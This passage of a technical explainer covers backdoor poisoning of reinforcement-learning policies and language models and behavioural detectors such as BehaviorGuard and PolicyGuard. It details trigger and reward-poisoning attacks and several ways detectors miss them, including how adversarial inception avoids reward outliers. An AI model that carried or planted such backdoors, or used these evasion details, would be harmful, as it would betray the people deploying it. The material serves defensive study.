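# Detecting poisoned machine-learning models and reinforcement-learning policies from anomalies in their behaviour

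## What does it mean to find a poisoned model by its behaviour?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data or rewards so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker usually wants the misbehaviour to stay hidden until a moment they choose. Such a hidden behaviour is called a backdoor or trojan, and the input that activates it is called the trigger. A trigger may be a patch of pixels, a phrase, or a sequence of moves by an opponent in a game. Behavioural detection looks for poisoned models by examining the actions they take, the classes they predict, or the text they write. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, explains that such detection is needed because many organisations buy their models from vendors or download them from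 public repositories, and can see little or nothing of the training.

In an early case, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (*TrojDRL*, 2019) trained neural networks to play the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle knocks a ball against a wall of bricks, and tampered with a small part of the training. At regular intervals they stamped a 3×3 patch of pixels on the upper left corner of the screen. In the strongest version of the attack, they forced the network to take one target action on half of the stamped screens and gave it a reward of +1. On the other half they forced a different action and gave a reward of −1. Without the −1 rewards, the network would learn that stamped screens were good whatever action it took, and the target action would have no advantage over the others. About 20,000 stamped screens out of 80 million (0.025%) were enough for the attack to work.

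With no patch on the screen, the poisoned networks played normally. Networks poisoned by three versions of the attack lasted on average 660, 621 and 741 screens before losing a life, compared with 613 for a network with clean training. With the patch on every screen, they lasted 24, 26 and 20 screens, roughly the time between two hits of the ball, while the clean network lasted 723. Across the six games that Kiourti and colleagues tried, the networks with a target action chose it 99 to 100% of the time when the patch was present.

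Each of these networks is a policy, a function that turns an observation (here the screen) into probabilities over actions. Breakout has four actions, so at every time step the policy outputs four numbers that add up to one, its action distribution for that step. A behaviour distribution is the collection of these numbers over thousands of steps, or of a single score computed from each step's numbers. Its tail holds the rare, extreme values, such as those from the few steps at which a policy puts nearly all its probability on an action it seldom takes. A tester needs a clean baseline, the same statistics taken from normal behaviour, to judge whether any of these values are odd.

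Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, write the attacker's aim as two conditions. On an ordinary input x, the backdoored policy should match a clean one:

π_bd(·|x) ≈ π_clean(·|x)

On the same input with the trigger added, f(x), it should match whatever policy the attacker wants:

π_bd(·|f(x)) ≈ π_target(·|f(x))

A behavioural test can use only these two lines. Either the two sides of the ≈ in the upper line differ enough to measure, or someone has to obtain f(x).

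### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Ordinary testing runs a model on inputs like those it will receive in use and counts its mistakes. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained one clean and one backdoored agent to cross a small grid without stepping into lava. The backdoor's trigger was a cross formed by lava squares. Across 1,000 episodes (runs from start to finish) without that cross, both agents scored about 95%.

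Even a long test can easily miss a rare trigger. If the trigger turns up by chance with probability p on any one input, n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1−p)^n. A 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once requires (1−p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1−p). Since ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1−p) is close to −p for small p, n is about 3/p. If p is one in a million, the tester needs about three million inputs for a 95% chance and 4.6 million for a 99% chance. A thousand inputs without incident rule out, at 95% confidence, only triggers that turn up more often than about three times in a thousand.

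3/p is a minimum, because the formula assumes that the inputs are independent. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so three million frames provide far fewer than three million independent chances to meet the trigger. A tester who does meet the trigger may also fail to notice its effect. Kiourti and colleagues had to keep their patch on the screen for 20 to 26 frames on average to make the player lose a life. A patch that appeared once, briefly, might do nothing. Even an early loss would hardly stand out, because the length of the clean network's lives varied widely, with a mean of 613 screens and a standard deviation of 364.

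p may even be zero, in which case no amount of ordinary play will reveal the trigger. One such trigger is a patch in the corner of the screen, which Breakout never draws. Vyas and colleagues also built a Breakout trigger from a missing brick, which looks normal but is practically impossible under the game's mechanics.

### Three routes for a behavioural test

A tester who cannot rely on finding the trigger by chance can try to detect the poisoning without it, wait for it to appear after the model is deployed, or search for it.

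A tester without the trigger can run the suspect model on ordinary inputs and compare its behaviour distribution with that of models known to be clean. The aim is to find a trigger-free trace, a difference between poisoned and clean models that shows even when no trigger is present. This can work only if the ≈ in the upper condition is loose enough to allow a detectable difference. Yu and colleagues argue that a policy which has to switch reliably to the attacker's behaviour must bias its action probabilities even on ordinary inputs, and that the bias shows in the high quantiles and the tail. If they are right, a modest number of episodes could reveal whether a policy is poisoned, whereas testing three million inputs without such a trace might not.

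But a poisoned model may show no trace of its backdoor until the trigger appears. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) tried what they call a hard-coded attack, which joins a separate malicious policy to the normal one with, in effect, an if-statement. The normal policy chooses every action until the trigger appears and the malicious policy takes over, so the untriggered behaviour contains no trace, however finely one measures it. Anyone who could inspect the model's internals would probably spot the second policy quickly. Backdoors that come from training, however, use the same weights for normal and malicious behaviour, and experiments are needed to find out whether they leave a measurable trace.

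Waiting for the trigger means running a detector alongside the deployed model to catch the backdoor when it activates. PolicyGuard, Guo and Huang's method, fits a statistical model to pairs of states and actions from normal play, and raises an alarm when that model is unusually uncertain about a new pair. It can handle the hard-coded attack, because the malicious policy must eventually act. The baseline of normal play can come from the suspect model itself, run in an environment that the tester trusts. Such a baseline would be useless for trigger-free traces, because the tester would be comparing the model with itself. Run-time detection cannot clear a model before anyone installs it. It also has to be quick. In Breakout, an alarm is useful only if it comes within the 20 or so screens before the player loses a life.

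In active search, the tester takes the attacker's role and tries to make the agent fail. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) applies this to competitive games, where the trigger is a sequence of an opponent's moves. The method negates the suspect agent's reward and plans the opponent's moves to maximise the total negated reward over the game, using as few trial games as possible. Any sequence that drives down the agent's return counts as a trigger. This avoids the 3/p problem because the planner searches for bad outcomes instead of relying on them to occur by chance.

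Bad outcomes can have causes other than poisoning. As Reese and colleagues point out, a network that keeps misclassifying one kind of input may contain a trojan or may simply be badly trained, and a clean network can still fail on an adversarial example, an input optimised to fool it. False positives were a major issue throughout their programme, TrojAI. Searching for a trigger also requires some assumption about what the trigger does. Kiourti and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, a method from image classification that reconstructs a candidate trigger for each possible output, on their poisoned Breakout policies. It recovered a patch close to the real one for a policy with a single target action, but failed for a policy whose trigger set off random actions, because there was no single output to work back from. Even so, Reese and colleagues judge this family of methods, which they call trigger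 inversion, to have been arguably the most successful in TrojAI's competitive rounds, though it required a lot of computation.

In their purest form, behavioural tests use only a model's outputs, so they work on a model that the tester can run but not inspect. Tests of weights check the stored parameters for statistical oddities without running the model, and tests of activations examine the values inside the network while it processes an input. Both need access to the model's internals.

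### Model, episode or step

Whichever route a tester takes, detection can work at three levels. Model-level detection decides whether a model is poisoned, which is what a buyer wants to know. Episode-level detection decides whether the backdoor affected a particular run, and step-level detection decides whether it affected a single input or time step. TrojAI worked mostly at the model level. Its evaluators trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, and asked the competing teams for the probability that a given model had one. PolicyGuard works at the step level. Guo and Huang stress that it must judge each step without seeing later ones, whereas an earlier method, SHINE, needs the complete episode to identify the affected steps.

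Vyas and colleagues give an example of detection at the level of the episode, though their method uses neuron activations rather than behaviour. They recorded the normal activation range of 64 neurons over 10,000 episodes without a trigger, then counted how many activations fell outside that range in a new episode. Their best detector caught 92% of episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without one. These results do not show whether the detector could tell a backdoored agent from a clean one in an episode where the trigger, a cross of lava, never appears.

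Papers do not always keep the levels separate. Yu and colleagues have the model-level aim of helping a defender who has downloaded a finished policy find out whether it contains a backdoor. But they say their detection measurements are meant to identify trigger activations, and for the competitive games their appendix describes comparing 1,000 clean episodes with 1,000 triggered ones. A high score on that comparison means that the detector can tell triggered play from untriggered play, but the defender does not have the trigger and can only produce untriggered play. Supporting the model-level claim would require comparing untriggered episodes from poisoned policies with untriggered episodes from clean ones.

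### How to read a detector's accuracy

Nearly every detector computes a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of poisoned cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either.

In a hypothetical example, a detector scores nine models, four of them poisoned. The poisoned models score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the clean ones score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0.

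| Flag every score of | Poisoned models flagged | TPR | Clean models flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 of 5 | 0.00 |
| 5 or more | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |
| 3 or more | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. The area under it, called the AUROC or often just AUC, is the chance that the detector scores a random poisoned case above a random clean one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one poisoned and one clean model. The poisoned scores of 9 and 8 are each higher than all five clean scores, the 6 is higher than four of them, and the 3 is higher than three. The poisoned model therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. A detector that guessed would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

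AUROC covers all thresholds at once, so it is useful for comparing detectors whose scores are on different scales. The TrojAI programme first graded its teams with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and found that the teams were putting a lot of effort into adjusting their probabilities. Reese and colleagues switched to AUROC to reward the ability to tell trojaned models from clean ones.

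What AUROC leaves out is how the detector does at the threshold somebody will actually use. The toy detector's 0.85 is compatible with missing half the poisoned models, if the user will not tolerate a single false alarm. (Neither AUROC nor the two rates reflect how rare poisoned models are among those tested, which matters a great deal in practice.)

These rates also mean different things at different levels of detection. Measured per step, PolicyGuard reached an AUROC of 0.864 against a recent attack on Breakout, with a TPR of 0.796 and an FPR of 0.097. Guo and Huang cut their episodes off at 200 steps, so if the same FPR held throughout a clean episode of that length, it would produce about 19 false alarms. A user who treated any single alarm as proof of a backdoor would wrongly flag almost every clean policy within one episode. Under the same rule, and if errors were independent from step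 to step, keeping false alarms to 5% of clean episodes would require an FPR per step of about one in 4,000.

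## Who poisons models, and what can the defender see?

An attacker can plant a backdoor at any stage from when the training data is collected to when the finished model is downloaded. The stage affects what traces the attack leaves and who could notice them. For example, an odd reward during training may be recorded in a log that the buyer of the finished policy never sees.

### Where attackers get in

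Some attackers alter only the training data. Many large datasets consist of files hosted on servers across the web, and some of those servers' domain names expire. Reese and colleagues describe a tactic that the security researcher Will Pearce presented in 2023, in which an attacker buys an expired domain and serves altered files to everyone who later downloads the dataset. In one experiment they review, poisoning just 0.1% of a language model's pre-training data had effects that persisted through later safety training.

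A reinforcement-learning agent usually generates its own training data by acting, so the attacker targets the environment instead of a fixed dataset. In the weaker of two scenarios that Kiourti and colleagues consider, the attacker supplies or tampers with the environment and can change the agent's observations and rewards, but not its actions. The victim runs the training and can watch it, so the changes have to be hard to notice.

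The strong attacker in the other scenario runs the training, typically as a contractor, and can also override the agent's actions. An intruder on the training server has similar powers. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea assume such an intruder in *SleeperNets*, and cite Verizon's count of 5,175 breaches in 2024 to support the assumption. Insiders already have access, and Reese and colleagues mention press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged model training by altering code.

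An attacker can also edit the weights or architecture of a finished model and pass it on. Researchers have shown that an altered model can reach users under a name that looks almost the same as a trusted one. The security firm Wiz found weaknesses in the hosting platforms of SAP and Hugging Face that exposed customers' private models.

It is unclear how often models are poisoned in practice. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody was seeing hidden triggers in the wild, and that TrojAI's detectors had found no coordinated attack among models in public repositories. This is only mildly reassuring, because they also consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. The known attacks on reinforcement learning come from researchers, who have mostly tried to make them effective and need few resources.

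### What the attacker has to keep unchanged

The two conditions in the previous section require a poisoned policy to match a clean policy's action probabilities on ordinary inputs and a target policy's on triggered ones. Researchers who build attacks usually aim for something easier. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, state the two aims as follows, where a* is the attacker's target action and f(x) is again the input x with the trigger added:

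Attack success: maximise the average over x of π_bd(a*|f(x))

Stealth: minimise the average over x of |V_bd(x) − V_clean(x)|

V(x) is a policy's expected total reward from x onwards in the untampered environment. A poisoned policy is stealthy in this sense if it has the same return as a clean one. This is a weaker condition than having the same action probabilities, because policies with quite different probabilities can have the same return. For example, when the ball in Breakout is far from the paddle, a clean policy might move left with probability 0.3 and a poisoned one with probability 0.6. If both still get to the ball in time, the stealth measure is zero.

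Kiourti and colleagues also define stealth by return, as do Cui, Han and colleagues in *BadRL*. If poisoned policies leave a trace in their action probabilities even without the trigger, part of the reason may be that these attackers had no need to remove it. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues explicitly leave detectability at test time to future work. An attacker could also try to match a clean policy's action probabilities, which a later section discusses.

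Kiourti and colleagues also require that the clean policy perform about as well with the trigger as without it. Otherwise the trigger might confuse any policy, and the loss of performance would not demonstrate a backdoor.

### Attacks that put a trigger on the screen

TrojDRL, the attack by Kiourti and colleagues on Breakout and other Atari games, comes in three versions. The strong-targeted version, described earlier, forces the agent's actions on stamped screens. The weak-targeted version uses the same rewards but does not change the agent's actions. The untargeted version forces random actions and rewards all of them, and it needed more poisoned screens than the targeted versions.

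The targeted versions are obvious once the trigger appears, because the policy chooses one action almost every time, whereas a clean policy nearly always spreads its choices over several. The untargeted version makes the policy spread its choices too widely for the situation, so a test for one overused action would miss it. Both signs last as long as the patch stays on the screen.

Cui and colleagues designed BadRL to shorten that exposure. It estimates how much expected return the agent would lose at each moment by taking the target action instead of the best one. In Breakout, a wrong move matters little while the ball is travelling away, but can lose a life when the ball is about to pass the paddle. BadRL adds the trigger only when the estimated loss is high, both in training and in use, and varies the trigger from one observation to the next.

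Cui and colleagues report success after poisoning 0.003% of training steps, or 2,400 screens in a training run of 80 million. That is about an eighth of TrojDRL's 0.025%. A detector then has only a few isolated but very damaging mistakes to find. BehaviorGuard's correction mechanism acts by default only after five abnormal steps in a row, so it would never act on a single one. Cui and colleagues also argue that heavy poisoning disturbs the policy even when no trigger is present. If they are right, sparse poisoning should also leave fainter signs in the policy's behaviour without the trigger.

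However, the attacker needs a simulator of the victim's environment to work out at which moments an attack would do serious harm. Cui and colleagues think this requirement is reasonable, and give the example of an attacker who collects driving data in the same area as the target vehicle. Rathbun and colleagues object, in *SleeperNets*, that a company training on a proprietary environment is unlikely to give anyone such access.

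### Rewards that give the attack away

Attackers who alter rewards risk leaving values in the training log that the environment could never produce. Kiourti and colleagues describe their rewards as "in-band" because they scale all rewards to between −1 and 1. But in a game whose rewards run from 0 to 1, a reward of −1 is impossible. In other environments, the attacker may need far larger values.

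*Adversarial Inception* has a toy environment that shows why. At the start the agent has two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other ends the game with nothing. The attacker wants the agent to end the game whenever the trigger is present. With a discount factor γ, a reward one step later counts γ times as much, so the good action is worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ)

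If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the agent can earn a reward of 1 at every later step, continuing the game is worth 99 in future rewards. An attacker who stays within the environment's maximum reward of 1 can make ending the game worth only 1, even by forcing the agent to take that action during training. TrojDRL's method gives a reward of c for the target action and −c for any other, so it works only if c > −c + 99, which means c must exceed 49.5.

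SleeperNets sets the poisoned reward according to the return that would follow the action. At γ = 0.99, it would give the good action a reward of −99, which cancels all the return that follows, and give ending the game a reward of 1. It also adjusts the previous step's reward so that the trigger does not change the value of ordinary situations. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy for ordinary inputs in the poisoned environment is also the best one in the clean environment. The proof concerns the return of an optimal policy, so it does not rule out a trace of the poisoning in the action probabilities of a network whose training stopped short of the optimum.

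The log, however, contains a reward of −99 in an environment where rewards lie between 0 and 1. A check that flags any reward outside the natural range catches this with no false positives. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards naturally lie between 0 and 1, Rathbun and colleagues saw rewards as low as −5 and as high as +6 when they ran TrojDRL and SleeperNets without limits. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which can destroy the attack even if nobody notices it.

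Adversarial inception keeps every reward within the range already seen. After an episode ends, the attacker edits the agent's record of it so that the target action, taken when the trigger is present, appears to have led to an outcome that actually came from a better action. In the toy environment, ending the game then appears to be worth 100, compared with 99 for the good action.

With rewards restricted in this way and 0.3% of steps poisoned, the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs in Q\*bert, compared with 56% for SleeperNets and 23% for TrojDRL. In Frogger, where one wrong move can end the game, it again reached 100%, compared with 0% for SleeperNets and 4% for TrojDRL. In a simulated motorway merge, it reached only 62%, even with 10% of steps poisoned. Rathbun and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that rewards in this task are always positive, so the attacker cannot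 penalise the agent for ignoring the trigger.

Inception removes the reward outliers but leaves other signs. The substituted actions never took place in the environment, so a trainer with a separate, secure log of executed actions could in principle find the mismatch. Once the policy is in use, a successful attack makes it overwhelmingly prefer one action on triggered inputs, as TrojDRL does.

The attack's guarantee covers only the rewards used in training, so it doesn't keep the score up after deployment, although Yu and colleagues cite the attack as evidence that rewards may look normal while a backdoor is active. In Frogger, for example, an agent still loses if the trigger makes it step in front of a car. Rewards after deployment will look normal only where the target action is harmless, as standing still often is in Breakout.

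### Attacks through other agents

In BACKDOORL (Wang et al., 2021), the trigger is a sequence of legal moves by the victim's opponent, so no foreign patch ever appears in the victim's observations. After the trigger, the victim switches to a policy that loses quickly. According to *SleeperNets*, the attacker has total control of the training and uses imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy demonstrated behaviour.

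Defeats are a poor warning sign in a game that the victim often loses anyway. When Yu and colleagues ran this attack on simulated sumo wrestlers, the victim won 33% of matches without the trigger and 16% with it. If matches were independent, the victim would lose five in a row about 13% of the time even without the trigger.

The action distribution is another sign, but it changes in the opposite direction from Breakout, where TrojDRL made an otherwise steady policy more erratic. A clean wrestler's behaviour varies a lot because it has to respond to its opponent. Yu and colleagues found that BACKDOORL's policies varied unusually little, and attribute this to the fixed strategy that the attack imposes. A detector that flagged only excessive variation would therefore miss the poisoned wrestler.

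MARNet, by Chen and colleagues (2022), attacks teams of cooperating agents. Yu and colleagues describe it as combining a trigger, altered actions and altered rewards to make the attacker's agent behave abnormally. In their own tests, with a particular texture as the trigger, the win rate fell from 99% to 22% for teams trained with one standard algorithm and from 95% to 36% for teams trained with another.

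A sudden fall from near-certain victory is much easier to notice than a few extra defeats in sumo, but its cause may be harder to find. Yu and colleagues expect deviations to be synchronised across the team or tied to particular roles. Clean agents also have to respond when a teammate behaves strangely, so an agent that acts abnormally does not necessarily carry the backdoor.

### What the defender has to work with

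The defences differ in how much they require of the defender. The table compares ToxScreen, a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models by Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), with four defences that protect policies. BIRD, by Chen and colleagues (2023), reconstructs a trigger and then fine-tunes the policy to remove the backdoor. PolicyCleanse (2023) looks for abnormal total rewards in competitive games. The rows for BIRD and PolicyCleanse follow the descriptions by Guo and Huang and by Yu and colleagues.

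| Method | Access to the model | Clean environment or clean runs | Trusted reference model | Training data | Knowledge of the behaviour feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities | Yes | Depends on whose runs form the baseline | No | No |
| PolicyGuard | Actions only | Yes | No | No | No |
| BIRD | Weights, including the value network | Yes | No | No | Assumes abnormal rewards |
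| PolicyCleanse | Actions and total rewards; weights for repair | Yes | No | No | Assumes that the agent fails |
| ToxScreen | Weights and generated text | No, but needs test prompts | No | No | Yes |

Detectors that need only a policy's actions require the least access, but actions can reveal much less than the probabilities behind them. If a deployed policy always takes its most probable action, an outsider can't see that action's probability fall from 0.9 to 0.6. If the policy samples its actions from their probabilities, a tester can estimate those probabilities by repetition, but needs about 2,500 draws from the same state to measure a probability of 0.5 with a standard error of one percentage point. PolicyGuard avoids this problem by working with the actions directly. BIRD requires the most access because it needs the value network, which estimates future reward and helps to train the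 policy. A vendor doesn't need to supply this network, because the policy can play without it.

None of the five methods needs the training data. This seems sensible, because a dishonest contractor will not hand over data that reveals the poisoning, and Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker may have deleted it. Even the complete data may not help much. Kiourti and colleagues tried to pick out poisoned screens by grouping the network's internal activations, but failed. They suggested that there were too few poisoned screens to form a separate group.

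Hughes and colleagues also consider it unrealistic to assume that the defender has a trusted reference model or prior knowledge of the trigger. Their auditor checks a language model for secret loyalty to a particular person and has no clean version to compare it with. Their objection to reference models is less convincing for small policies. Kiourti and colleagues could train an Atari policy in about 2.4 hours on a single machine with four graphics cards, so a suspicious buyer could train some clean ones. But a buyer who can do that has less reason to use an untrusted policy, and Yu and colleagues assume a defender who lacks the resources to retrain.

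Whether BehaviorGuard needs a reference model depends on which policy produced its "clean executions". Yu and colleagues say the statistics can come from limited offline interactions or old execution logs. If a different, clean policy produced those runs, the defender has a trusted reference. If the suspect policy produced them, the defender needs no reference but cannot look for trigger-free traces.

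Searching for a trigger without using prior knowledge of it is also difficult. The most successful search in *ToxScreen* tried about 24,000 random words and word fragments from the model's vocabulary and ranked them by how often they set off the feared behaviour. However, Hughes and colleagues added the true trigger to the list and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. A real defender could try every word individually, but could not count on the list containing the right phrase if the trigger were several words long.

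Assuming that the defender knows which behaviour to look for is more reasonable for language models than for policies, because an auditor can write test prompts for refusals or for hostility towards a named person. Defences for policies usually look for failure at the task instead. BIRD and PolicyCleanse may therefore miss a backdoor that serves the attacker without reducing the agent's reward.

All four policy defences rely on a clean environment or clean runs. These are easy to get for an Atari game with a patch as the trigger, because the tester can install an untampered copy of the game. They are harder to get if the attacker tampered with the training environment, because a victim who returns there to record normal behaviour may also record triggered behaviour. Old logs may contain triggered behaviour too. In competitive games, the tester needs honest opponents as well as untampered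 software, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents may require a new baseline. For a robot or a car that learns on real roads, the tester cannot install a clean copy of the environment and has to decide which past journeys to trust.

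## How does BehaviorGuard read the tail of a policy's action distribution?

BehaviorGuard, which Yu and colleagues presented at the AI conference IJCAI in 2026, is based on the argument that serving two aims must shift a policy's action probabilities, even when no trigger is present. The shift would appear mainly in the rare steps with extreme probabilities, so BehaviorGuard measures how extreme each step is and how many rare steps a run contains.

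The argument is plausible, because training a network in one behaviour can disturb the other, but the conflict is not inevitable. Rathbun and colleagues prove that SleeperNets leaves the best ordinary policy unchanged, which implies that a network with enough capacity and training could in principle learn both behaviours without compromising either.

### Scoring one time step

The tester first records clean play and computes, for each action k, the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of the probability that the policy gave to that action. At step t of the run under test, the policy gives action k the probability p_t,k. The Behavioural Drift Score (BDS) of that step is half the sum of the squared standardised deviations over all K actions:

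BDS_t = ½ Σ_k [(p_t,k − μ_k) / (σ_k + ε)]²

The small constant ε prevents division by zero when an action's probability never varies. The table shows the calculation for two steps of a hypothetical policy with three actions.

| Action | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | Probability at an ordinary step | Squared deviation | Probability at an extreme step | Squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
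| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 20.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 | 196 |
| Half the sum (BDS) | | | | 0.25 | | 111.25 |

Action 3 contributes 98 of the 111.25, partly because its probability barely varies in clean play, so a given change in it raises the score more. If the policy had put 0.90 on action 1 and 0.05 on each of the others, the BDS would have been 15.6. An attacker who can choose the target action can therefore lower the score by picking one that clean policies already use often and with varying probability.

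In clean play, the squared standardised deviation of any action averages 1, by the definition of the standard deviation. The average clean BDS is therefore K/2 (ignoring ε), or 1.5 with three actions.

The formula uses one mean per action for all states, which is a serious weakness. Suppose an agent can only go left or right. It goes left with probability 0.9 when the ball is on the left and 0.1 when the ball is on the right, and the ball spends equal time on each side. The mean probability of each action is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4. At every step both probabilities are exactly one standard deviation from their means, so the BDS is always 1. If a trigger makes the agent go left with probability 0.9 when the ball is on the right, the BDS is still 1. Even an agent that went left at every step, and lost every life, would have the same score throughout as a clean agent.

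BDS can therefore detect action distributions that would be unusual in any state, but it misses those that are wrong in the current state and normal in others. PolicyGuard, by Guo and Huang, avoids this weakness because it evaluates each action together with the state in which the agent took it. How much the weakness matters depends on how strongly the clean policy tends to favour a single action. The networks that Kiourti and colleagues poisoned took the target action almost every time the trigger appeared. A probability close to 1 stands out if the clean policy usually spreads probability across several actions, but not if it often gives one action a probability that high.

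### From single steps to a verdict on a run

A run of 2,000 steps produces 2,000 scores. Yu and colleagues turn them into a smooth curve with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve over each observed score and averages all the bells:

f(b) = (1/Nh) Σ_i φ((b − BDS_i)/h)

N is the number of scores, φ is the standard bell curve, and the bandwidth h sets the width of each bell. The estimated density is high where many steps have similar scores and low where few do.

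To decide how low a density counts as rare, the tester fits a curve of this kind to the clean scores, reads its height at each clean step, and uses the 5th percentile of those heights as a cut-off. The tail statistic is the share of steps in the run under test whose density falls below the cut-off, which is about 5% for clean play that resembles the baseline. Rare scores are usually high, but an unusually low score would also count towards the tail.

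The published algorithm computes the density for a run under test from that run's own scores, not from the clean ones, so anomalies that keep recurring stop counting as rare. Suppose that h is 0.5, the cut-off is 0.02, and every triggered step scores 111.25. In a run of 1,000 steps, a single triggered step has a density of about 0.0008, which is below the cut-off. With 200 triggered steps, the density at 111.25 is 0.16, eight times the cut-off, so none of them counts towards the tail. In this example, 26 triggered steps are enough to raise the density above the cut-off and remove the attack from the tail statistic.

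Other kinds of change also affect the tail statistic weakly or not at all. If poisoning raised every score by the same amount, the fitted density would shift with the scores and the statistic would stay at 5%. If the scores had a bell-shaped distribution and poisoning doubled its width, the statistic would rise to about 12%. If the density were fitted to clean runs instead, the same doubling would raise the statistic to about 33%.

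The algorithm partly makes up for this by also using the mean BDS of the run. In the example with 200 triggered steps, the mean rises from about 1.5 to 23, which would be hard to miss. Both statistics are then put on a common scale by subtracting their average over clean runs and dividing by their standard deviation over clean runs, which gives two z-scores. The composite score is

(z_BDS + z_tail) / √2

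Dividing the sum of the two z-scores by √2 would give the composite score a standard deviation of 1 on clean runs if the z-scores were independent. They probably aren't, since the same steps affect both, but the alarm threshold doesn't rely on independence because it is set at the 95th percentile of the composite scores of clean runs. If those scores followed a standard normal distribution, the threshold would be about 1.6, and a run with z-scores of 2.0 and 1.5 would be well above it, with a composite score of 2.5.

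The threshold is set so that about one clean run in 20 will exceed it. One alarm is therefore weak evidence that a model is poisoned, and a tester would have to count alarms over many runs. In 1,000 independent runs, a clean policy that matched the baseline would cause about 50 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 7. A poisoned policy whose untriggered runs exceeded the threshold 10% of the time would cause about 100. Counting alarms could therefore reveal even a small effect of poisoning on untriggered runs, as long as the baseline was right.

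### When poisoning makes a policy steadier

Yu and colleagues plot the distribution of BDS for clean and backdoored policies in two games. In Breakout, the clean policy's scores are bunched together, while those of policies poisoned with the three versions of TrojDRL are more spread out and have heavier tails. The pattern is reversed in the sumo game, where the clean wrestler's scores spread widely and those of the wrestler poisoned with BACKDOORL are bunched together. Yu and colleagues attribute the bunching to the attack's fixed strategy.

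The formula for BDS shows why the direction matters. If a suspect policy's probability for action k has mean m_k and standard deviation s_k, its average BDS is

½ Σ_k [s_k² + (m_k − μ_k)²] / σ_k²

Suppose poisoning leaves the means unchanged and doubles the standard deviations. The average BDS rises fourfold, from 1.5 to 6 with three actions. The scores also spread out, which lowers the density curve and puts more steps in the tail. Both z-scores rise, and the run exceeds the threshold.

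If poisoning halves the standard deviations instead, the average BDS falls to 0.375. The scores bunch together, the density curve becomes taller, and fewer steps fall below the cut-off. Both z-scores are negative, and BehaviorGuard raises an alarm only for high composite scores, so it would pass this policy however abnormally steady it was. If a policy is steady around the wrong means, its average BDS may go up while its tail statistic goes down, and the two partly cancel.

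In competitive games, Yu and colleagues add a third statistic, the density change rate, rather than also raising an alarm for unusually low scores. This rate is the average absolute change in the height of the density curve from one step to the next over the run. For example, heights of 0.30, 0.28, 0.31, 0.05 and 0.29 at five successive steps give changes of 0.02, 0.03, 0.26 and 0.24, which average about 0.14. The detector converts this rate to a z-score as well and adds it to the other two in a weighted sum.

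Yu and colleagues expect the rate to rise because a backdoor's activation abruptly changes the game as each player reacts to the other. The rate may also rise for a simpler reason. The area under a density curve is always 1, so packing the same scores into half the width doubles the curve's height and the changes in height from step to step. (This assumes that the bandwidth shrinks with the spread of the scores, as it does under the usual rules for choosing it.) The density change rate therefore tends to rise when the distribution narrows, which allows a detector that looks only for high scores to catch the narrowing.

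Yu and colleagues tested the addition on three games between simulated bodies, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes per game. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and in Run to Goal, two four-legged "ants" race towards opposite finish lines. The table gives the AUC, and the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Game | AUC: BDS and tail only | AUC: change rate only | AUC: all three | TPR: BDS and tail only | TPR: change rate only | TPR: all three |
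|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Sumo | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Run to Goal | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The improvement is large, particularly at the low false positive rate that a user would want. With 1,000 clean episodes, a 1% false positive rate is only ten false positives, so the TPRs are less certain than the AUCs. The density change rate alone also does better than BDS and the tail statistic together, so in competitive games the share of rare steps is not the main source of BehaviorGuard's accuracy.

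Without the change rate, the AUC for the wrestlers was 0.80, so triggered episodes usually had higher composite scores than clean ones. This is a little puzzling, because if triggered wrestlers were simply steadier around the same means, they would usually score lower and the AUC would be below 0.5. Either the steadier play came with a shift in the means, or the narrow distribution in the plot does not describe triggered play.

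### Results in Atari games

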